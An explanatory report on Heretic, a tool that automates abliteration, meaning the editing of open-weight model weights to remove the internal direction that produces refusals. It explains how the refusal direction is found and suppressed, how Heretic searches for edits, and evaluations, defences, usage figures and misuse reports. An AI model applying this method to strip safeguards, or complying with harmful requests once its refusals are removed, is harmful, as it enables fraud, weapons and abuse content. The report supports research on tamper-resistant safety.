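# Heretic, the 2025 tool that automates the removal of refusals from open-weight language models

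## What Heretic is and how it spread

Heretic is a free program that edits open-weight language models so that they stop refusing requests. The developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released it in 2025. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters. Heretic automates abliteration, an editing method that grew out of a 2024 research finding about how refusals arise inside language models. People who make models modified this way usually call them "decensored" or "uncensored".

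### Open weights and refusal training

A language model turns input into output using its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and, for some models, OpenAI, publish the weights as files.

Developers train most chat models in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns many facts and skills from an enormous quantity of text. In the second, the developer teaches it to hold a conversation, follow instructions, and decline requests that the developer considers harmful. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that some harmful requests get through despite this refusal training, while users complain about refusals of innocuous ones.

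A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct such failures as it finds them. It can see what people ask, close accounts, add a filter or replace the model overnight. It has no such control over a downloaded copy. The copy runs on the user's own computer and needs no internet connection, so the developer can't see how it is used, as NPR points out. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep running the old one. Taking the original off the download page doesn't affect copies people already have. Refusal training in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand people who can change the weights that produce the refusals.

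### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a very small change to a model was enough to remove refusals. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "direction" is a line along which that point can move. The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared the average activity for the two groups. From the differences, they picked the direction that affected refusal most and disturbed other behaviour least. This "refusal direction" is a pattern that is present when the model refuses and largely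 absent when it complies.

The researchers then tested both suppressing and strengthening the refusal direction. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Suppressing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe. The team needed the classifier because they counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as apologies, so a model that produced only gibberish would otherwise have counted as compliant.

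In the reverse experiment, adding the refusal direction to the models' activity made them refuse harmless requests too, from a set of 100. A Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two experiments showed that refusals depended on the direction and that adding it was enough to cause them, so the evidence was causal rather than only correlational.

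Arditi and colleagues also made the suppression permanent by editing the weights so that the model could no longer express the refusal direction, a technique called abliteration. The computing cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error of the original models' scores. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The researchers noted that its questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

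The edit worked better on some models than on others. On a different set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 per cent under their standard system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request. The edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4 to 23 per cent with Meta's standard prompt, and 61 to 80 per cent without it. The Llama 2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its wording did not explain the whole gap.

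The edit also shows why refusal is separable from knowledge. Earlier methods undid refusal training by training the model further, often on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Abliteration needed the requests but no answers, so the knowledge in the edited models' answers must already have been in their weights. Refusal training had left that knowledge in place and taught the models to refuse. For the same reason, abliteration cannot supply anything a model never learned. A modified model that knows little about a subject may give a wrong answer to a question it would once have declined.

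Arditi and colleagues described their work as more an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction, and warned that their findings might not apply to larger or later models. They did not know what the direction stands for, and thought it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. They also did not think their work had much changed the risk of publishing weights, since further training could already remove refusals.

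### Whether one direction is enough

*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety in multilingual models, summarizes two 2025 studies that complicate earlier findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, any of which could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal and showed that each works independently. A model can therefore still register a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing it, which partly answers the question that Arditi's team left open.

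*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because a request seems unsafe, is beyond the model's abilities or is too vague. Each category had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content policy lay closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing too much. The study attributes this to a common core that refusals share, with further features for each category that shape how the refusal sounds. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

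So a single direction describes refusal incompletely but is surprisingly useful for changing it. An edit based on that direction should remove most refusals, with the number left over varying from model to model. Developers may be able to increase that number. In a later Hacker News exchange, one user asserted that newer models receive training that spreads refusal out to resist abliteration, although another considered the removal of refusals from open-weight models a solved problem.

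### What Heretic automates

Before Heretic, abliteration required an expert to work by trial and error. The expert had to adjust the edit and test the model repeatedly, because an edit that is too weak leaves refusals behind and one that is too strong damages the model. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory.

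Heretic automates the trial and error by testing many versions of the edit and scoring each in two ways. One score is the number of harmful test prompts that the model still refuses. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the modified model's word probabilities have moved from the original's on harmless prompts, with zero meaning no change. Heretic searches for edits that keep both numbers low. Weidmann wrote in *Heretic*, the documentation published under his GitHub user name, p-e-w, that users don't need to understand a model's internals. He also claimed that the results rival the work of human experts, citing a comparison on one Google model in which Heretic's version refused as rarely as two others and diverged less from the original.

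The second score distinguishes Heretic from a cruder tool that would remove refusals regardless of the damage to the model. A low KL divergence means that the model's predictions on harmless prompts have barely changed, but one can only infer from this that its reasoning and factual knowledge are intact. p-e-w conceded that metrics and automated benchmarks are no substitute for human evaluation.

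Weidmann credited Arditi's team with the scientific idea behind Heretic. Other abliteration programs existed too, and Heretic's search runs on general-purpose optimisation software. Its main contribution was to combine abliteration with automated search in a form that people without training in the field could use. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety*, a commentary from March 2026, also emphasises how easily people can now alter a model's behaviour after its release.

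### Release and reception

Weidmann created the project's public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, on 21 September 2025. At the end of that month it had one star (a GitHub user's bookmark), according to the software directory ecosyste.ms. Heretic became widely known in mid-November through r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines, and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

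p-e-w quoted several admiring users in the project's documentation. One had been sceptical until a Heretic version of an OpenAI model gave long, well-formatted answers on sensitive topics. Another found that the edit had not destroyed the model's intelligence. Praise chosen by the developer is weak evidence of quality, but it does show that this audience wanted a model that no longer refused and was otherwise unchanged.

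The Hacker News thread was more divided. Supporters complained more about who decides what is forbidden than about any particular forbidden subject. The user RandyOrion argued that when large companies say "safety", they mean protecting their own interests, and joshcsimmons feared that people were replacing their own moral judgement with one that a model's makers had chosen. Others described needless refusals. One had asked GPT-4 how much aspartame it would take to sweeten the ocean, and the model declined because this would harm the ecosystem.

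Critics pointed to the list of harmful prompts that Heretic uses by default, which covers subjects including hacking, fraud, terrorism, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. The user alwa saw no intellectual diversity in getting a model to write about such things and expected the attempt to provoke heavy-handed regulation. Another user, felipeerias, thought it naive to suppose that nobody would use the tool to get the information it unblocks. Defenders answered that Heretic uses the prompts to find the refusals, and that they do not show what users want from the model afterwards.

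A related objection was that a tool tuned on prompts about crime might not remove political censorship, which many in the thread said was what they minded. The user halJordan replied that the most serious subjects trigger the strongest refusals, and that if one direction governs all refusals, removing it for those subjects removes it for all others too. Research on refusal categories partly supports this. The directions for different categories share an effect, but removing any one of them can leave other components of refusal in place.

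Majromax made what is probably the most useful technical point in the thread, that the list of prompts is repetitive. It has a dozen differently worded requests about insider trading, and the separate list for testing the result has six more. When the prompts for tuning and testing an edit are so similar, the edit can look more thorough than it is. Weidmann, who took part in the discussion, described an error that can make an edit look less thorough than it is. OpenAI's gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may mention refusing even when the answer complies. Heretic then detects the trigger words and wrongly counts the response as a refusal.

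Two users disagreed just as much about the finished models in the later Hacker News exchange, and neither gave measurements. The user hleszek wrote that a Heretic version of any new open-weight model appears within days of its release. The user jakkos replied that every abliterated model they had tried, including Heretic's, had lost capability and still often refused or produced garbage.

### Growth and continuation

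Interest kept growing through 2026. NPR cited research by Alice that found the program gaining popularity on GitHub from February. In March a similar tool, Obliteratus, drew attention, and a commenter on Hacker News objected that Heretic had been doing the same job for some time. SourcePulse's *heretic by p-e-w* recorded 21,748 stars eight months after the repository's creation, and the count had reached about 44,000 by late November. Star counts do not show how many people ran the program.

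Weidmann archived the repository on 28 November 2026, so people can still read and copy the code there but can no longer change it. He died in late November 2026. Heretic's licence, the GNU Affero General Public License, lets anyone alter and redistribute the code, and contributors continue the project in a successor repository.

The project's aims have also widened. In November 2025 a Hacker News user asked Weidmann whether the approach might work on something other than refusals, such as correctness in mathematics. The successor repository, Vinay-Umrethe's *heretic*, still lists removing censorship first, but adds suppressing "slop", the stock phrasing typical of machine-written text, and reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them.

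## What controlled tests found when refusals were removed

Most of the independent evidence on Heretic comes from one researcher, Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), he tested Heretic and three other abliteration programs on 16 open-weight models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), he tested a later version of Heretic on newer, mostly larger models. Both studies use the two measures that Heretic tries to keep low, the number of refusals and the KL divergence, and both give reasons to distrust them.

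### The two measures

Heretic counts how many of 100 harmful requests a model refuses by searching the start of each answer for 33 words and phrases typical of refusals. This is fast enough to repeat for every version of an edit. But it can mistake compliance for refusal, as it did with the gpt-oss models, and miss refusals that are worded unusually.

KL divergence measures how much a modified model's predictions differ from the original's. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. For each token, one divides the original probability by the new one, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies the result by the original probability. The KL divergence is the sum of these values over all the tokens.

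Suppose only two words are possible. The original model gives the first a probability of 80 per cent and the second 20 per cent, and an edit changes these to 60 and 40. The first word contributes 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.23, and the second contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about −0.14. The KL divergence is their sum, about 0.09. If the edit had swapped the probabilities to 20 and 80, the divergence would have been about 0.83.

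Heretic averages this figure over 100 harmless prompts, using only the first word of each answer. An edit could leave that word unchanged and still cause arithmetic errors several lines later.

### The project's own test

The comparison p-e-w cited in Heretic's favour used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The original refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts. Heretic's version and two earlier versions that people had made by hand each refused 3. Heretic's version had a KL divergence of 0.16, against 0.45 and 1.04 for the other two. In the two-word example, those figures would mean the first word's probability fell from 80 per cent to about 53, 34 and 15 per cent respectively.

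p-e-w took the lower figure to indicate less damage to the model. But the test covers one model, which the tool's author chose, and Heretic searches for edits that do well on exactly these two measures. It also counts refusals on the same 100 prompts that it uses to choose the edit, so a count of 3 is probably optimistic.

### Eight models compared

In the 2025 comparison, Young measured both quantities after running Heretic on eight models. Three of the models also had scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from before and after the edit.

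| Model | Refusals left (of 100) | KL divergence | Change on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 2 | 0.076 | no original score |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16 | 0.043 | −4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.317 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.056 | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 | 0.210 | not tested |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 25 | 0.248 | −18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 1.646 | not tested |
| StableLM 2 12B | 54 | 1.605 | not tested |

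Young reported a correlation of 0.87 between KL divergence and remaining refusals, and a recalculation from the eight pairs of figures gives the same number. The more altered models therefore tended to keep more refusals. Young called this consistent with a trade-off between removing refusals and leaving the rest of the model alone, but a trade-off should produce the opposite pattern. Such a trade-off may well exist across gentler and harsher edits of a single model, but a correlation across different models can't show it.

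A better explanation, which Young also hypothesised, is that some models are harder to edit, so Heretic alters them a lot and still leaves many refusals. But the evidence for this depends on Qwen2.5 and StableLM. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.31, which means little with six models. The refusal count for Qwen2.5 is also doubtful, because in a separate check on 150 harmful prompts, keyword matching counted half of an abliterated Qwen2.5's answers as refusals, while a classifier trained to recognise refusals counted none.

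Yi's mathematics score fell by more than a quarter, from 70.9 to 52.1 per cent. No model lost more than 1.6 points on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, or HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Young suggested that mathematics scores fall most because a small disturbance early in a calculation can ruin the final answer, and that refusal and mathematical reasoning might depend on some of the same mechanisms inside a model. But two other edits of Yi, made with different programs, left its mathematics score within about 1.5 points of the original. Abliteration therefore doesn't have to cause a loss this large, though the other edits may have removed fewer refusals, since Young published refusal counts only for Heretic.

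KL divergence predicted these losses poorly. DeepSeek had the lowest KL divergence of the eight models but lost 4.5 points, while Mistral, with a KL divergence seven times as high, lost almost nothing.

### A larger test on newer models

Three models are too few to settle that point, but Young's 2026 study tested many more. It started with five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release, and used several editing methods to make 42 modified versions. The ten original models had 4 to 32 billion parameters. An automatic judge then assessed the modified models' answers to 972 harmful prompts, almost none of which were in the data Heretic used to find its edits.

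The original models refused 80 per cent of these prompts on average and the modified ones 32 per cent. The modified models varied widely, with one refusing fewer than 1 per cent and another 90 per cent, slightly more than before it was edited. These figures don't show the most that abliteration can do, because Young limited both the search and the permitted KL divergence. Eight modified models that other people had already published refused only 6 per cent on average in the same test.

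Weidmann had reported that standard abliteration worked easily on older models but often failed on the latest ones, and had added a method that does not use a refusal direction. Young found no uniform trend across pairs of older and newer releases. After edits based on a refusal direction, the newer release retained between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one. With Weidmann's newer method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more.

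Chance could account for much of this. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models from a different random starting point, the refusal rate typically moved by 9 points and once by 25. Only one increase, in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, exceeded the variation expected from chance under both of Young's estimation methods. The Hacker News claim that newer models resist abliteration may therefore hold for some models, but Young did not test whether their training was the cause.

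The average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. Some individual scores fell further, and one model lost 13 points on a coding test. Across 56 modified models, including repeat runs and control edits, Heretic's KL divergence had essentially no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03), so it is a poor indicator of whether a modified model can still reason. A measure that covered whole answers correlated more strongly (−0.48).

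Keyword counts did somewhat better, coming within a point of the automatic judge on average, but for a single model the two typically differed by 7 points in either direction. No person checked the answers, so it isn't clear which was right.

### Changes beyond refusal

Some users want fewer refusals because models refuse some of their ordinary work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examines models that refuse or soften legal material. Abliteration ended needless refusals on a standard set of safe prompts, and the share of summaries that toned down their source fell from 12.3 to 3.7 per cent. But the success rate of harmful requests rose from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent, and it was 82.5 per cent for another, already public abliterated version of the same model.

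General test scores in the court study changed by at most one point, except on TruthfulQA, where the model's score fell by 7.1 points. Arditi's team had found a smaller drop on the same test.

An edit can also change answers unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared models on 21,600 decisions under uncertainty, each predicting whether something would go up or down in a given week. The models didn't refuse any of these tasks, but abliteration made their decisions more optimistic. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would probably not detect this shift.

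Some of what users would call censorship remains after abliteration. Young cites a 2026 study by Ju-Chun Ko in which abliteration removed refusals but left a bias about Taiwan that varied with the script of the text. The study is relevant to the argument on Hacker News about political censorship because a model can learn a slant from its training data and express it without refusing, and there is no particular reason to expect abliteration to remove that slant.

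### From compliance to harmful help

In the 2026 study, a second classifier judged 75 per cent of the answers that were not refusals to be harmful, so a fall in refusals does not mean an equal rise in dangerous assistance. Some models evade a request without declining it, or surround a partial answer with disclaimers. About two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals also reached the study's length limit, so the classifiers often saw only the beginning of an answer.

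An answer classified as harmful may still not work. The classification depends on what the text appears to provide, and nobody in these studies tried to follow the instructions. Tasks with checkable results better show the difference between complying with a harmful request and carrying it out successfully. Young describes an experiment by Isaac David and Arthur Gervais (2026) in which abliteration raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In a 2026 study by Cristina Carleo and colleagues, abliterated coding models complied with requests to insert security flaws into programs, but their success rate depended on model size.

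This fits the evidence from Arditi's team that abliteration adds no knowledge. Removing refusals matters most in a model that is already capable of harm, so these results are somewhat reassuring about small models but much less so about strong ones. The strongest open-weight models are far larger than any that Young tested.

### The test of 21 models

Researchers defeated the safeguards of 21 leading open-weight models, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (August 2026). Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor who worked on the test, warned that a capable model without guardrails could cause harm on a scale that no person could achieve by hand.

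The underlying paper, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the AI security non-profit FAR.AI, covers tampering in general. It tests each model under nine kinds of tampering. Eight involve further training on harmful or harmless material, and one disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs. The paper mentions abliteration as one of the methods that make tampering more accessible but does not test it, so its results are not evidence about Heretic.

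The tests show how weak refusal training is against people who can change a model. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. They counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Within that limit, every model reached at least 0.74 under its most damaging attack. Further training on harmless material also raised the scores for harmful requests, so a developer who adapts a model for an ordinary purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards.

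Without the limit on lost capability, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent when the researchers maximised its harmfulness score. Hossain and colleagues doubted that a model in that state could give much practical help with anything harmful.

None of the 21 models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and five were experimental versions of one Llama 3 model with added defences, so "leading" is a generous description of the sample. Some of the others had weak safeguards to begin with. A Mistral model, for example, scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 afterwards. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores between 0.86 and 0.93, so greater size offered no obvious protection.

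### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers can try to train a model so that its refusals survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. In a version released by its inventors, a defence called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model scored 18 per cent on the general test, against about 45 per cent without the defence. Some defences helped considerably against a deliberately weakened attack. On one Qwen model, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under the weakened attack, but it made little difference against the full-strength one.

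Researchers have reported better results with defences aimed at abliteration, and Young collects several of these results. Lei Yu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model while suppressing its refusal direction, so that it learned to refuse without it, and the success rate of attacks that remove the direction fell from 53 to 10 per cent. Harethah Abu Shairah and colleagues taught models to give longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more of the answer. Abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary models. Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith tested a defence against Heretic itself, planting false directions in a Llama 3 model to mislead the tool's search. Heretic's success rate dropped from 88.7 to 18 per cent.

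These effects are large, but each was reported by the people who proposed the defence, and outside tests have often been less favourable. Kevin Kuo and colleagues found in 2026 that a simple form of abliteration still succeeded 79 to 98 per cent of the time on a Llama model with defences against further training, compared with 99 per cent on the undefended model. A defence against one kind of tampering may do little against another. The 21-model test included a model defended with Yu's method, and it too exceeded 0.74. Young also warned that defences built around a refusal direction could become less useful as people adopt editing methods that don't use one.

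Mark Russinovich accepted that people will remove refusals, and in 2026 he proposed a different approach in which the model learns to give false answers to most hazardous requests once they do. If this works reliably, a low refusal count would be almost useless for judging how much dangerous help a modified model can give.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering acts earlier, by keeping dangerous material out of the training text. Its best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O’Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that first appeared in 2025. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon.

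The filter first searched every document for terms associated with the subject, and more than 90 per cent of documents passed. The stricter version removed all the rest. In the milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents for the final part of training and restored those it classified as safe. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing that training required.

The team tested the models with a public exam on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they had to complete statements without seeing a list of options, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. The team then tried to teach them the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, but the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards had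 typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The experiment did not involve abliteration. The models had no conventional refusal training, so Heretic would have had little to remove. Abliteration also could not have exposed much about the filtered subject, because the models had learned very little of it.

These findings are limited because the models were small and far from the state of the art, and the filter covered only one subject, in which dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. Filtering out fraud or hacking would be harder because they draw on skills that people also want a model to have. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. They recommended combining filtering with other safeguards, although none of the combinations they tested withstood every attack.

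The AI researcher Kawin Ethayarajh has raised another objection, that a model without knowledge of a danger may be unable to recognise malicious use. It might, for example, help with a step in dangerous biology that a more knowledgeable model would have refused. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments can't settle this because they tested the models' knowledge, not their ability to recognise malicious requests.

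## How widely Heretic was used and what is known about misuse

### Counting models and downloads

The figures for Heretic's use come from its developer, Weidmann (p-e-w). In late March 2026 he wrote that other people had made and published well over 1,000 models with the program, and by 10 May he had raised the figure to well over 3,000. The number did not necessarily triple in six weeks, because the documentation may have been out of date. Weidmann also told the Financial Times that the total had passed 3,500 and that people had downloaded these models 13 million times, according to the newspaper's May story, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

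The independent counts cover modified models in general, so they can't be used to check Weidmann's figures directly. Most concern Hugging Face, a website where people publish open-weight models. NPR reported how many models the site listed as abliterated. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gave the number tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Two academic studies appeared before Heretic was widely known. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) used model pages that matched safety-related keywords. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used machine learning to find uncensored models through their links to other models and to harmful training data.

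| Date | What the count covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Uncensored models, made by any method | over 11,000 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| October 2025 | Model pages matching safety-related keywords | 8,608 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| March 2026 | Models made with Heretic | well over 1,000 | p-e-w |
| May 2026 | Models made with Heretic | over 3,500 | Weidmann, in The Irish Times |
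| May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | over 6,000 | NPR |
| July 2026 | Models on Hugging Face with any of three tags | over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker |

These numbers don't form a trend. The largest is the earliest, probably because that study included models made by older methods and did not rely on labels. One modified model can also appear several times, since people compress it to run on smaller computers or merge it with other models and publish each version separately.

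NPR's figure of 6,000 is the most useful for judging growth because it comes with an earlier figure for the same kind of model, about 600 in 2024. Heretic would account for more than half of the 6,000 if every model made with it were on Hugging Face and labeled "abliterated". Some may have other labels or be published elsewhere, so Heretic's actual share is uncertain, but it is probably large.

Download counts are an even worse measure of the number of users. Someone who tries five models in three sizes each adds 15 downloads, and an automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts. Many downloaded files are never opened. But one person can also copy a model for friends or use a single download to run a service for thousands of customers.

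Weidmann's figures average about 3,700 downloads per model, but downloads vary widely between models. One Heretic version of a Qwen model had 552,026 downloads in July, according to Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization*. Demand for uncensored models was high before Heretic existed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found one with more than 19 million installs, which exceeds Weidmann's total for all Heretic-made models.

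### The Financial Times test

The Financial Times and Alice, the AI security company, found in tests that modified models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. A version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing the sexual abuse of children. The Financial Times also used Heretic to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware. The modified model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to answer. The Irish Times named Heretic only in connection with the Llama model, so the Gemma version may have been made with another tool.

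Ten minutes is less than the times p-e-w gave for a powerful consumer graphics card, which were about 45 minutes for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 20 to 30 minutes for a model half that size. The newspaper did not state the size of its Llama 3.3 model. Meta's main release under that name has 70 billion parameters, too many for most home computers to handle comfortably. The journalists may have used a smaller version, a faster machine or a shorter search.

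Even the longer times reported for removing refusals are hardly an obstacle. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was enough for this kind of work, though a machine at that price could handle only small models.

The test shows that journalists could quickly remove a well-known model's refusals and that the modified model would answer questions the original had declined. It does not show how often it would do so, because a news story reports a few striking examples. It also does not show that the answers were correct or that they gave a reader more than a library or search engine would.

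Alice sells safety testing to model developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In separate research, Alice abliterated six model families and compared their responses with those of the originals. This design is better than a demonstration because it can separate the effect of the edit from weaknesses a model already had.

### Reports of misuse

The clearest link between Heretic and crime is a post on a cybercrime forum. One user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic, according to research by Alice that NPR cited. It is not known whether the first user tried Heretic or whether it helped.

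The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reported that a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. This crime is much more serious, but its connection to Heretic is weaker because the report did not identify the AI. It could have been a model modified with any tool, and the participant could have been boasting.

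Several users on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. These statements are easier to believe because many people want such material and ordinary chatbots often refuse to produce it. But pornography involving adults is legal in many countries, so generating it isn't necessarily misuse.

Some people also publish modified models for hacking. Stokel-Walker found several on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them for offensive cybersecurity. The makers of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Offensive cybersecurity can include attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, so the label alone doesn't show a criminal purpose. Still, anyone could download some of these models without explaining why.

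Criminal use of uncensored models is better documented than criminal use of Heretic. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research that found cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. Weidmann did not dispute that criminals use these models, and told NPR that this followed from AI models being tools.

No publicly known court case or official report ties a Heretic-made model to a completed crime. Criminals also do not always need a modified model. NPR noted that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence and create sexual images of children.

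Samuel Hunter is a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. He worries more about the encouragement in a modified model's answers than about the information. Hunter described abliterated models that responded to a plan for a bombing with cheerful enthusiasm, and feared the effect on someone with no other social contact. A count of refusals would not distinguish a model that merely answers from one that encourages the user.

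### Terrorism and the largest models

In a pilot study in July 2026, the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were publicly available versions whose makers had removed the safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. The organisation did not say which tools the makers had used.

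The other models were not safe either. Across the whole sample, models refused outright only 57 per cent of the time, and about a third of answers gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when a request was given a research purpose instead of an openly harmful one, although the technical content was the same. Each prompt was tried only once, so a persistent user would probably get more help. Removing refusals therefore makes a model more dependable for someone planning violence, but unmodified models already provided part of that help.

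Tech Against Terrorism argued that a modified model on a private computer would suit terrorists well because it is cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt, and no company can monitor it or cut off access. More sceptical researchers expect generative AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks that involved operational help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. The total does not separate modified models from ordinary chatbots, so it doesn't show how much abliteration has contributed.

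The organisation also cautioned that abliteration is uncertain in the largest models and in many cases makes them perform worse. The most capable open-weight models are among the largest, and the controlled tests of Heretic covered much smaller ones. The largest models are also too big to run on home computers, though a company with enough hardware could run a modified version and sell access to it.

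Despite the difficulty, researchers have already carried out refusal-removal experiments on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Stokel-Walker also reported on test results that Anthropic published in September 2026 for GLM-5.3, the flagship model of the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Because the tests were separate, they do not show how much hacking ability the model kept after the removal.

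People have since published modified versions of GLM-5.3, and the maker of one claims it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. That figure alone does not show how useful the model would be in an attack.

### Legitimate uses and paid services

Security work is the best-established legitimate reason to want a model without refusals. Defenders need to write and study attack code, and to a model their requests can look the same as a criminal's. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, its staff asked leading closed models to analyse the captured attack code, but the models' guardrails blocked the work. The staff finished it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on the company's own machines. Refusals can therefore obstruct defence, although the incident doesn't establish that the staff needed an abliterated model.

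Schwartz told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Hunter said law enforcement might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Content moderation is another plausible use, since a company training a filter for threats or abuse needs many examples, which an ordinary model may refuse to write. Ordinary models also needlessly refuse some professional tasks, such as summarizing the criminal cases in the court study.

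Businesses began selling access to abliterated models in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that a start-up called Abliteration AI launched a hosted service in September at that price. Its intended uses include security testing and generating artificial data to train or test other software. The German technology site heise online observed in *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) that the service helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse. By October, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offered access to abliterated models from several providers through a single connection.

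These services show that a market exists for models without refusals, but not how much of it depends on Heretic. They also let customers use models too large for their own computers, but without the privacy of running a downloaded copy at home.

### Why so little use is visible

Most of what is known about Heretic's users comes from sources such as forum posts, published models and download counts. Their conversations with the modified models usually stay on private computers.

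The results of misuse rarely show which tool was used. A fraud victim sees the scam message but not the program that wrote it. Police who seized a suspect's computer might find a modified model on it, but they would have to recognise it and establish that the suspect used it for the crime. Even then, the evidence might not become public until a trial months or years later.

The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare, especially for fraud and other crimes in which text generated by a modified model looks like any other text. It is slightly stronger evidence that misuse in major attacks is rare, because investigators search suspects' devices closely and journalists follow the cases. But Heretic had been widely known for only about a year by late 2026, and few investigations from that period would have reached court.

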